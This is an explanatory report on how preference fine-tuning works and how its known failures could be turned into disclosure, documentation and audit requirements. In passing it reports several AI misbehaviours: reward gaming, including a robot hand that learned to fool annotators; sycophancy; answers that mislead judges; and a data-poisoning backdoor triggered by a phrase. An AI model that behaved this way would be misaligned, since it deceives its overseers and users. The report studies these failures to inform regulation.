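# Turning the known limits of preference fine-tuning into regulatory requirements

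## How preference fine-tuning works and what a rule can ask of it

In preference fine-tuning, developers train an AI model further on judgements of which outputs are better. During pretraining, the long first phase, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing. All later training is called post-training, and it includes preference fine-tuning. The best-known form of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first applied RLHF mainly to control problems, such as moving simulated robots. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard method for language models in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous.

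Preference fine-tuning shapes much of what people notice about a chatbot, including its tone and many of its refusals. Researchers have catalogued how this training goes wrong. A regulator's ability to use their findings depends on how the training works, because each step leaves different records with different parties.

### From a comparison to a trained model

A pretrained model does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, replies with two plain sentences about Bush and his terms of office. Part of that difference comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example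 answers. RLHF usually starts from a model that has been fine-tuned this way.

Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot their landlord has kept the deposit for two months, and asks what to do. To collect a comparison, the developer has the model write two answers. One states that the landlord has broken a thirty-day deadline and the tenant should sue. The other explains that deadlines differ from place to place, asks where the tenant lives and suggests a written demand first. An annotator, a person who judges outputs to produce training data, reads both and picks one. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts at this stage.

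Each comparison records a prompt, two answers and which answer won, but not how much better the winner was. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can lead training to favour the worse answer. In its example, an annotator always values one kind of answer at 1. The annotator values another kind at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks it and scores it at 0 in the rest. The second kind is worth 4 on average, but the first wins 60% of the comparisons, so training favours the first.

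The second step turns the picks into a reward model, a model that predicts annotators' judgements and expresses them as a single number. Developers often build it from the fine-tuned language model itself, with an added layer that outputs the score. Most use an old statistical formula for paired choices, the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also take as their starting point. For two answers to the same prompt, $A$ and $B$, it amounts to:

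$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(s_B-s_A)}$$

The formula assumes that annotators have a hidden score for every answer, here $s_A$ and $s_B$. $P$ is the probability that they pick $A$, and $\exp$ is the exponential function. $P$ depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $A$ leads by one point, and 95% when $A$ leads by three.

Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so the developer fits an approximation, $r_\phi(x,y)$, which gives a score to answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and whose adjustable parameters are $\phi$. Fitting means making this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

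$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(1+\exp\big(r_\phi(x_i,b_i)-r_\phi(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big)$$

$N$ is the number of comparisons. In comparison $i$, $x_i$ is the prompt, $a_i$ the winning answer and $b_i$ the losing one, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The loss is larger when the reward model scores the losing answer above the winning one. If most annotators preferred the confident answer about the deposit, the reward model will score confident legal answers highly, whether or not they state the law correctly.

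Adding the same constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt changes none of its predictions, so a published reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. An inspector would want to know how often the model's predictions match comparisons that were left out of its training data. The formula also rests on assumptions that no amount of data can test. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces several of these, including that every preference can be measured and that a higher score means better behaviour. It also points out that people's preferences drift over time, while reinforcement learning treats the reward as fixed.

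In the third step the language model writes answers to a supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

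The language model in training, which the technical literature calls the policy, is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over those prompts and the answers the model writes to them. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the trained model differs from that copy. It is the average, over answers the trained model writes, of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

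The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on answers like those of the starting model, and its scores are reliable only for similar answers. Without the penalty, Casper and colleagues report, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution of the objective, in which an answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. A one-point lead in reward therefore multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but this single configuration setting still largely determines how strongly the reward model's errors affect the finished chatbot.

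### Variants, and what developers report using

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the solution above around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the language model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$\pi$ is the model that would be optimal for that reward, and $Z(x)$ is a normalising term that depends only on the prompt. $Z(x)$ therefore cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's, so the developer can train the language model directly on the comparisons. Such a developer has no reward model to show an inspector, only the comparisons and the models themselves. However, anyone who can get answer probabilities from both the starting and the finished model can calculate which of two answers the training implicitly favours, and by how much.

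With AI feedback, a language model rather than a person compares the answers. Its main human guidance is a written rubric, and the rest of the process can stay the same. People then make their choices by writing the rubric and selecting the judging model, so regulators should ask about both.

Reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks replaces the learned reward with a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses the same form of objective as RLHF, including the drift penalty, but the reward is either 0 or 1. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developer preferred this approach because every training prompt had an unambiguous check, so there was no reward model whose noise could swamp the signal. No such program exists for the tenant's question, or for most decisions about when a chatbot should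 refuse.

Developers now mix these methods, and the mix keeps changing. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a fully open model that went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a general reinforcement learning stage that combines fixed rules with two kinds of reward model, one of them generative. Its developers also added answers by human experts because they had seen that models trained only on model-written text drift towards verbose and formulaic prose. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merged them through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists on them. This distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of the previous version. Lambert finds similar merging in Kimi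 K3, with nine specialists, and in Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten, but adds that laboratories are far from unanimous.

Developers now rely less on preference tuning for tasks with checkable answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that it "shapes taste well and correctness poorly" and that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work. It is still useful for conversation, style and much safety conduct, where no checker can replace it. It is hard to establish how large a part it plays in the leading closed models because, as Lambert notes, the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

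A rule about "reward models" would miss DPO, and one about "human annotators" would miss an AI judge applying a rubric. A definition that covers any signal a developer uses to rank or score outputs is more likely to stay applicable as methods change. Thresholds based on computing power can also miss relevant cases. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) observe in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* that the EU AI Act contains no technical definition of fine-tuning. They add that the European Commission's guidelines rely on a threshold of one third of the original training compute, which may miss changes that use little compute but alter behaviour substantially. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, the model that made automatically checked training famous, took 147,000 GPU-hours, against 2.8 million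 for pretraining the underlying model. Another company doing that work on DeepSeek's model would have used about 5% of the original compute, well below the threshold.

### Where the failures arise

The 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues sorts 23 problems by the step that produces them. Ten concern the feedback, five the reward model and six the optimisation of the policy; two more come from training the reward model and the policy together. The survey also calls each problem either tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could reasonably address it, or fundamental, meaning that overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Thirteen fall on the tractable side and ten on the fundamental. These are some of them:

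| Step | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting comparisons | Careless mistakes; unrepresentative or malicious annotators | Tasks too hard for people to judge; answers that mislead the judge |
| Fitting the reward model | Difficult and costly testing of the reward model | One score for people who disagree; wrong generalisations from correct labels |
| Optimising the language model | Vulnerability to adversarial prompts; loss of variety in answers | Good behaviour in training that fails in new situations |

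In the example of the tenant's chatbot, an annotator with no knowledge of housing law prefers the confident answer, so the reward model gives higher scores for confidence where the developer wanted accuracy. This mismatch is called reward misspecification. Overoptimisation occurs when the developer keeps pushing the score up after real quality has begun to fall. Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can start with annotators who like being agreed with, then pass through the reward model and optimisation. Shallow safety behaviour is a weakness of the finished model, whose refusals depend on small changes that later training or a clever prompt can undo.

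The distinction between tractable and fundamental problems matters to legislators because a rule could order developers to reduce tractable failures, but no instruction to "do RLHF properly" will end fundamental ones. Better pay, more time and quality checks reduce evaluators' careless mistakes but don't help when a task exceeds human judgement. For fundamental problems, the survey recommends either avoiding RLHF or compensating with other safety measures. A rule could require developers to state which measures they have chosen and show that they work.

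Casper and colleagues call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft, and describe several of their own classifications as marginal. They class vulnerability to adversarial prompts as tractable, even though they say nobody has certified robustness against practical attacks. They class the impossibility of representing a diverse society with one reward function as fundamental, but concede that it limits AI alignment as a whole, not only RLHF. "Tractable" therefore cannot serve as a legal standard for what a competent developer should already have fixed, only as a guide to where more work is likely to help.

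### Duties, access and the test for each failure

A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish information, such as how it recruited annotators and what instructions it gave them. A documentation duty requires the developer to keep records and give them to a regulator, though the public may never see them. An audit duty lets an independent party check the records or the model. A performance standard requires a particular result. For example, a model might have to keep to a correct answer in some minimum share of tests where a user disputes that answer. Such a standard needs a measure everyone accepts and a defensible threshold, and for many of these failures neither exists yet.

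Some disclosure is voluntary. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, has sections on training data and process and on crowd workers. But publishing training details in full can help others build models open to misuse. The 2023 survey lists RLHF details worth disclosing and suggests disclosing them privately to auditors where that danger is real.

What an auditor can do depends on the kind of access they have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines the main kinds. Black-box access lets an outside evaluator, someone independent of the developer who tests or audits the finished model, send it queries and study the replies. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the model's weights and internal activity and fine-tune it. Grey-box access falls between the two, for example by letting the evaluator see the probabilities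 the model assigns to each word. "Outside-the-box" access, which this report calls process access, covers training data, code, documentation and internal test results, and can extend to help from the developer's staff.

These kinds of access can't be ranked from least to most informative, because even white-box access leaves out information that matters for preference fine-tuning. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of the techniques each kind permits, white-box access allows attacks guided by the model's internals but no evaluation of the training data or methods. Someone with every weight of the tenant's chatbot still could not read the instructions its annotators received. An auditor who has those records still needs access to the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, since it yields concrete evidence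 about the particular system under examination.

Whether a known failure can become a workable requirement depends on what observable evidence the failure leaves, who holds that evidence, which duty would get it disclosed, and whether anyone other than the developer could check what is disclosed.

In the deposit example, annotators hurried and chose the confident reply, and the finished chatbot gives overconfident legal advice. Anyone who can query the chatbot can see this, but its replies don't show whether the cause was haste, bad instructions or the reward model. The evidence of haste is in time logs and in repeated items on which annotators disagreed, both held by the developer or its labelling contractor. A disclosure duty might lead the developer to publish an agreement rate, but outsiders would have to take it on trust. An auditor with process access could sample the original comparisons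 and have housing lawyers judge them again. But if the developer never recorded how long annotators spent or which of them made each choice, that information can't be recovered later, so a documentation duty has to apply before the first comparison is collected.

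## Proposals to disclose how human feedback was used, and whether disclosure works

At the end of their 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues made an early attempt to decide which records developers should keep. They listed eleven things that a company using RLHF could disclose, in four groups, with a reason for each. They had in mind models for high-stakes or safety-critical uses, and left open whether the disclosures should go to the public or only to auditors.

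| Group | What the developer would disclose | Risk it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | The pretraining process and its data | Biases the model had before any feedback |
| | How the developer selected and trained annotators | Malicious, unrepresentative or incapable annotators |
| | How it chose the examples for judging, and its defences against planted data if they came from a public application | Unrepresentative examples, too few hostile ones, poisoned data |
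| | The type of feedback, such as comparisons or numerical scores | Feedback too thin to convey what people want |
| | Quality checks and consistency between annotators | Weak quality control |
| Reward model | The loss function and the treatment of disagreement | Reward misspecification |
| | Results of testing the reward model, including red teaming | A reward model that favours the wrong behaviour |
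| Policy | Results of testing the trained model, including red teaming and tests for abilities such as deceiving people | Bad behaviour or dangerous abilities in the finished model |
| Systemic safety measures | Internal and external audits and red teaming | Risks that reviewers found, for which the developer should answer |
| | Expected risks and likely failures | Dangers the developer foresaw |
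| | Plans for monitoring and correcting failures | Problems after release that nobody is ready to fix |

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

OpenAI's 2022 account of InstructGPT shows what disclosure about annotators can reveal. OpenAI reported that it selected annotators for their agreement with its researchers' judgements, and that roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. These details allowed Casper and colleagues to identify a clear selection effect in the data. They also cited studies that had found ChatGPT models more politically biased after RLHF, but they could not establish that the selection caused the bias.

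The item on examples deals partly with sabotage. In some projects, annotators hold open-ended conversations with the model. A malicious annotator could prefer the harmful answer every time a certain phrase came up, teaching the model to misbehave whenever a user types that phrase. In 2023 it was unclear how feasible this was, though a similar attack on supervised fine-tuning had worked with very few examples.

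The list omits $\beta$, the setting that keeps the model close to its starting point and so limits the damage from the reward model's errors. It also omits annotators' pay. Casper and colleagues discuss pay separately, as a question of fairness, and cite Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid less than $2 an hour. But they also observe that developers often pay per example, which encourages annotators to cut corners, so pay is evidence about the quality of the data as well.

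A larger limitation is that the survey explicitly places more specific policy prescriptions beyond its scope and leaves them to later research. It sets no format, deadline or minimum level of agreement between annotators, so a developer could meet the item on quality checks with one sentence saying that it checks its annotators' work.

In their 2023 history of RLHF, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick made the related complaint that developers credited reward models with much of the method's success but published very little about how they trained or tested them. Their questions are more basic than the survey's and concern the assumptions behind any reward model. An auditor could not settle these questions by inspecting records, but a developer could state which assumptions it made and where it expects them to fail.

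### Disagreement and voting rules

The item on how a developer models disagreement looks like a technical detail, but it affects whose view wins. Suppose annotators compare three answers to the tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit: sue now, send a written demand, or wait another month. Sixty per cent of them rank the answers in that order. The other 40% put the written demand first, waiting second and suing last. The developer shows them each pair equally often, with these results:

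| Pair | Share of annotators choosing the first answer |
|---|---|
| Sue or send a demand | 60% |
| Sue or wait | 60% |
| Send a demand or wait | 100% |

Suing wins a majority against each of the other answers. But a reward model that fits the Bradley-Terry formula to these comparisons gives its highest score to the written demand, which wins more comparisons overall because annotators always prefer it to waiting. The model predicts that an annotator will prefer the demand to suing about 58% of the time, but 60% prefer suing. If the developer had never paired the demand with waiting, the reward model would have given suing the highest score.

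Neither result is a miscalculation, because majority rule and counting total wins (the Borda count) are both respectable voting rules. The developer chose between them, perhaps without noticing, when it picked a loss function and a set of pairs.

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, explains why more careful engineering won't remove the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy three modest conditions at once:

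- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person dictates the result.

The reward model in the example breaks the second condition, since comparisons with waiting reversed the order of the other two answers.

Abhilash Mishra applies this reasoning to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023). Mishra concludes that no voting rule is uniquely right for aligning a model democratically, so the law should make developers disclose the rules they use. Mishra also argues, from a related result by Amartya Sen, that a model aligned with everyone's values at once must override some individuals' private ethical preferences, and therefore recommends aligning models with narrower groups of users.

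One objection is that Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, and that information about how strongly people feel can offer a way round it. Ordinary comparisons don't record that information, so the objection supports collecting richer feedback rather than keeping current practice. Another objection is that annotators are not voters. Developers hire, train and instruct them, so the public learns little from a voting rule unless it also knows who took part and what they were told to value. Casper and colleagues add that democracies don't satisfy everyone's preferences either, yet tend to be more acceptable than less democratic systems. They suggest asking whether a method of combining preferences is acceptable, which people can debate only if they know the method.

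A rule could require disclosure of the loss function, the method of choosing pairs and any extra weight given to particular annotators. For a set of contentious prompts, it could also require the split among annotators alongside the split the reward model predicts. In the tenant's case, the disclosure would show that 60% of annotators preferred suing, while the reward model predicted that 58% would prefer the written demand. Readers could see the reversal without knowing the mathematics.

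Disclosures like these describe a system at one moment, but developers keep retraining their chatbots. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports, which developers keep updating to record what a system optimises for, the assumptions behind that choice and each later change. Gilbert's team wrote an example for BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot.

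Suppose the developer of the tenant's chatbot begins to reward shorter answers in March, and in April the chatbot stops asking users where they live. If the developer's report dated the change in rewards, an auditor could connect the two. But the developer writes the report, and may describe its goal ("helpful legal information") instead of what it measured (which answer hurried annotators picked), so a useful requirement would cover both.

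### What the Federal Trade Commission asked OpenAI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency in the US, has already asked OpenAI some of these questions. It did so in a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that comes before any lawsuit. The Washington Post published a partly redacted copy in July 2023. The FTC asked 49 questions and requested 17 classes of documents, according to *The FTC’s Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Mintz.

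The FTC asked for more information about OpenAI's process of "reinforcement learning through human feedback", according to The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice* (2023). The law firm Alston & Bird says the FTC's questions covered the training process, the individuals involved, the role of human feedback, and oversight. Mintz, another law firm, also lists questions about internal policies on overseeing human reviewers, how OpenAI retrains and refines its models, and how it assesses their safety before launch.

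These questions overlap with the survey's items on annotators and testing, but the FTC had a narrower purpose. It was investigating whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices involving privacy and data security or harm to consumers, including reputational harm. The Regulatory Review suggests that reputational harm gave the FTC a reason to examine OpenAI's retraining process, because chatbots invent damaging claims about real people. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* reports that the FTC also asked for OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about accuracy. With both sets of documents, the agency could compare OpenAI's promises with its practices.

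The FTC does not appear to have published any outcome, which is not unusual. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* explains that these investigations are normally secret and that many end without enforcement. Only a leak made the questions public, and OpenAI's answers remain private. The FTC's staff may have learned a lot about how OpenAI used human feedback, but outside researchers learned almost nothing. In a letter to the FTC, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, Senator Ted Cruz objected that the demand exceeded the agency's authority and extended to protected speech.

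The FTC has since opened a second investigation with a different emphasis. On September 30, 2026, the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. A person familiar with the demands told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that they cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. It is not publicly known whether they also cover human feedback.

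State governments also rely on consumer-protection law. Curi reports that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company misled users about its chatbot's safety.

Even if no consumer reads a disclosure, regulators can use it to enforce consumer-protection law. ArentFox Schiff points out that the FTC has long taken action against companies for making false public statements about privacy. If the developer of the tenant's chatbot published that housing lawyers had judged its legal answers, and its records showed otherwise, the FTC would have a similar case. But a developer that publishes nothing about its annotators avoids this risk. A disclosure duty would remove that advantage if it specified which facts developers must state.

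### Whether disclosure changes conduct

Publishing information is supposed to improve conduct because customers, critics and regulators react to it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three points where this process fails, which it calls fallacies. The paper covers training data in general, including scraped web pages and books, and the fallacies apply to feedback data to different degrees.

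The first is the specification gap, between a law's goals and the information it requires. California's generative AI law AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. Shen and colleagues distinguish such descriptions from access to the data itself. A description is enough to show which sources a developer used, but an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset to judge whether the data represents a population.

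The gap is at least as wide for feedback. A developer could truthfully report that its annotators came from 40 countries without revealing how often annotators from any one country were outvoted. Even the complete set of comparisons would not show which answer training favors, because that also depends on how the comparisons are combined. In the tenant example, majority rule ranks suing first, while the usual reward model ranks the written demand first from the same comparisons. Shen and colleagues similarly note that a developer can give minority views extra weight through the design of the training algorithm, which they say no transparency requirement covers. The EU does, however, ask developers to tell regulators about key design choices in its documentation form. A rule limited to "data" would also miss the two reward model items on Casper and colleagues' list.

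A law can require disclosures that nobody checks. AI policy often borrows the idea of nutrition labels, so Shen and colleagues looked at how those labels have worked in the United States. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained two court injunctions over misleading labels. A developer's payments to its annotators are harder to check than the vitamins in cereal, because testing the chatbot can't reveal them.

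AB 2013 has the same weakness. It names no enforcement agency and does not provide for audits. Shen and colleagues expect it to be enforced under California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. They also argue that an honest disclosure can expose a developer to copyright or privacy lawsuits that cost far more than the penalty for disclosing too little. Feedback data probably carries less copyright risk, since developers commission most of it. But disclosing that annotators disagreed about half the legal answers could help someone who lost money by following one of those answers to sue the developer.

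Feedback data is in one respect easier to check than scraped text, because annotators know their pay, their instructions and how long they had for each task. Shen and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to rely on complaints from data workers and vendors who can see that a disclosure is false. Annotators can do this only if they see the disclosure and are free to contradict it. A rule could require developers to send their disclosures to annotators, and could void contract terms that stop annotators from talking to a regulator.

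Disclosure may have no effect even when it is accurate and enforced, a problem called the impact gap. Shen and colleagues give three reasons. First, the audience may not understand the disclosure. American home buyers face 50 different disclosure forms for a federal home loan, and the forms have not curbed predatory lending. Second, customers may have no alternative. Third, companies may change the disclosure instead of the practice. After a US law required food labels to declare sesame, companies listed it more often because they were less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting it.

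Customers have more choice over feedback data than over pretraining data. Most developers pretrain on as much of the internet as they can, so a customer who objects to that has few alternatives. Shen and colleagues observe that companies differ more in the data they use for safety and preference alignment. A housing charity choosing a chatbot for its clients could therefore prefer a developer whose annotators included housing lawyers. An individual tenant is unlikely to read the disclosures, which is why Shen and colleagues want them to serve journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them for others.

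A more serious problem is that developers could manipulate the figures they disclose. Suppose a law made developers publish how often annotators agree. In a set of 1,000 comparisons, annotators agree on 90% of the 800 easy ones and 50% of the 200 hard ones, which gives an overall rate of 82%. The developer could report 90% by dropping the hard comparisons, but this would train a worse model, because the chatbot most needs guidance on the hard cases. A rule that requires developers to disclose an agreement rate should also require them to disclose how many comparisons they discarded and why.

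Shen and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from outside AI. For AI developers, the closest thing to a trial is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It gives each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses adequately. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. In December 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had changed both the indicators and the companies since 2024, so the 2024 and 2025 averages aren't directly comparable. Still, the scores give little support to the idea that public comparison steadily makes developers more open.

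Data labour was among the weakest areas from the beginning. In the 2023 edition, developers earned 17% of the available points on questions such as whom they employed for this work and what they paid. For the December 2025 edition, the researchers asked which of seven methods a developer uses to acquire data. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, RLHF on a model's own outputs would count both as having people create or annotate data and as using models to generate it. The assessors found that OpenAI described some methods but did not make clear exactly which ones it used. Even from a perfect answer, readers would learn only that people had annotated something. The index also measures openness, not quality, so a company can earn points by openly describing bad practice.

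The best evidence for disclosure is how researchers have used it. Casper and colleagues hope that transparency will improve developers' incentives, but the reason they consider most relevant to their own work is that it lets the research community track progress on RLHF's problems, a benefit that doesn't depend on consumers. For example, OpenAI's description of its InstructGPT annotators let outsiders find a selection problem.

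It did not start a trend, however. When OpenAI released its first model specification, Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* remarked that none of the biggest providers revealed much about their current RLHF process. Commercial secrecy is one likely reason. Another may be that companies that publish details attract criticism their silent competitors avoid. If so, requiring every large developer to disclose would work better than praising those that do so voluntarily.

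### Naming the technique or describing what it does

A legislator who wants these disclosures has to decide whether to name RLHF. The FTC has taken both approaches. In 2023 it asked OpenAI about human feedback by name. In September 2025 it launched a study of companies that offer AI companions, chatbots that can simulate human conversation and offer emotional support or advice. In its *Order to File a Special Report* for that study, the agency asked more broadly how each company "trained, fine-tuned, tested, red-teamed, audited, or analyzed" its models, and none of the 23 numbered requests mentions human feedback.

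The argument against naming the technique in law is that methods change faster than statutes. If a legislature had enacted the 2023 list word for word, developers using DPO or AI feedback could truthfully answer "not applicable" to some of its items, even though the risks remained. The list works better as a guide for auditors, who can adapt it to what they find.

Questions about human annotators would not reveal, for example, how closely AI feedback matches human judgment. Casper and colleagues cite three experiments in which people disagreed with an AI judge up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. A regulator would need to know where in that range a developer's judge falls.

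Supporters of specific wording reply that a company can answer a general question about fine-tuning truthfully but vaguely, for example with "We fine-tuned the model to be helpful and safe." Shen and colleagues warn that companies may comply with transparency laws through vague categories such as "publicly available online content". The equivalent for feedback would be "human-annotated data", which could mean feedback from housing lawyers or from crowdworkers paid per task.

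The FTC's 2025 order is harder to evade than its verbs suggest because it attaches conditions to them. It defines "describe in detail" as providing a narrative that explains every material change, with its date and the reasons for it. Companies must also produce supporting documents, and an official must swear to the report. Companies must list the measures they considered for reducing harm, including "alignment training" and fine-tuning, and explain why they rejected any of them. A company that retrained its chatbot to flatter users less, then dropped the change because people spent less time with it, would have to report both decisions.

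These conditions suit a private inquiry, in which officials can demand documents and ask further questions. Readers of a public web page can do neither, so a law that requires publication has to specify the contents in advance. General wording is therefore safer in a documentation or audit duty than in a duty to publish.

The two approaches can also work together. A statute could ask about every signal that a developer uses to rank or score outputs during training, while the regulator keeps a template with specific questions for each method. Shen and colleagues recommend a common format and repeated updating as technology changes, and the European Commission already has such a template for public summaries of training data. One for feedback might begin like this:

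| Question in the statute | RLHF or DPO with human annotators | AI feedback | Automatically checked tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what judged the outputs? | Recruitment, expertise, pay and instructions of annotators | The judging model, its version and its rubric | The checking program and who wrote its tests |
| How did the judgements affect training? | Loss function, choice of pairs, treatment of disagreement, $\beta$ | The same, plus any human corrections | Size of rewards and penalties |
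| How did the developer test the judgements? | Accuracy on comparisons left out of training; results of red teaming | Agreement with qualified people | Wrong answers that pass and right answers that fail |

The template would need regular revision, and a regulator without technical staff would struggle to keep up. The distillation used to train *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't fit any of the template's columns, because the original judgements shaped the specialist models and affected the finished model only indirectly. Unless the statute also covers signals inherited from teacher models, a developer could accurately describe the last stage of training and leave out every annotator, rubric and reward model used earlier.

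## Errors and disagreement among the people who give feedback

Labels, the judgements recorded in training data, cause problems for four main reasons. Annotators may be careless, or may be given a task they cannot judge. The developer may have recruited people whose views differ from the public's. Annotators may also disagree about values without anyone being mistaken, but training still has to produce one model.

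A regulator needs to know why feedback is wrong or disputed because the remedies differ. Collecting three judgements per comparison instead of one reduces careless mistakes, but three people who know no housing law will guide a chatbot for tenants little better than one. Housing lawyers would help with the law, but they would not settle whether the chatbot should encourage a nervous tenant to go to court.

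### Four sources of bad labels

Casper and colleagues attribute careless mistakes to boredom, fading attention and time pressure, and add that judging a model's outputs can be emotionally demanding. If annotators make mistakes independently, a majority vote corrects many of them. For example, when three annotators are each right 76% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. But annotators can also make the same mistake. People who must pick answers that satisfy certain constraints may all come to prefer evasive answers, which satisfy the constraints but tell the user little.

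Some tasks are hard to judge. In a 2022 experiment that the survey cites, people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Sometimes annotators lack the information they need. In another experiment, annotators watched flat images of a robotic hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into their line of sight, where it seemed to be reaching the object. Similarly, the tenant's annotators can't tell whether a thirty-day deadline applies because they don't know where the tenant lives.

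The selection of annotators is hard to assess from demographic figures, which show gaps in recruitment but are weak evidence about opinions. Anthropic reported in 2022 that 68% of the annotators it hired were white, from an initial pool that was 82% white. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

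Individual annotators do not have to be neutral. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that a balanced model can emerge from people who each take a clear stance, provided the stances differ. This works only if the developer combines their judgements in a way that preserves minority views.

### What an agreement rate can show

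Developers that report on label quality often give an agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people pick the same answer. Three early RLHF projects, published between 2020 and 2022, reported rates from 63% to 77%, some between annotators and some between annotators and researchers. These figures are dated but still useful for interpreting agreement rates.

Suppose two annotators each pick the right answer with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a$ is:

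$$a = p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Solving for $p$, and assuming that annotators do better than chance, gives:

$$p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Under these favourable assumptions, agreement of 63%, the bottom of the range, implies that each annotator is wrong about 24% of the time. Agreement of 77%, the top of the range, implies an error rate of about 13%. Two annotators choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 63% is only 13 percentage points better than chance.

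Estimating annotators' accuracy from how often they agree requires assuming that they beat chance, because annotators who are right only 24% of the time agree on 63% of comparisons, the same rate as those who are right 76% of the time. Accuracy that low is unlikely across a whole dataset but quite possible on questions where most people share a misconception.

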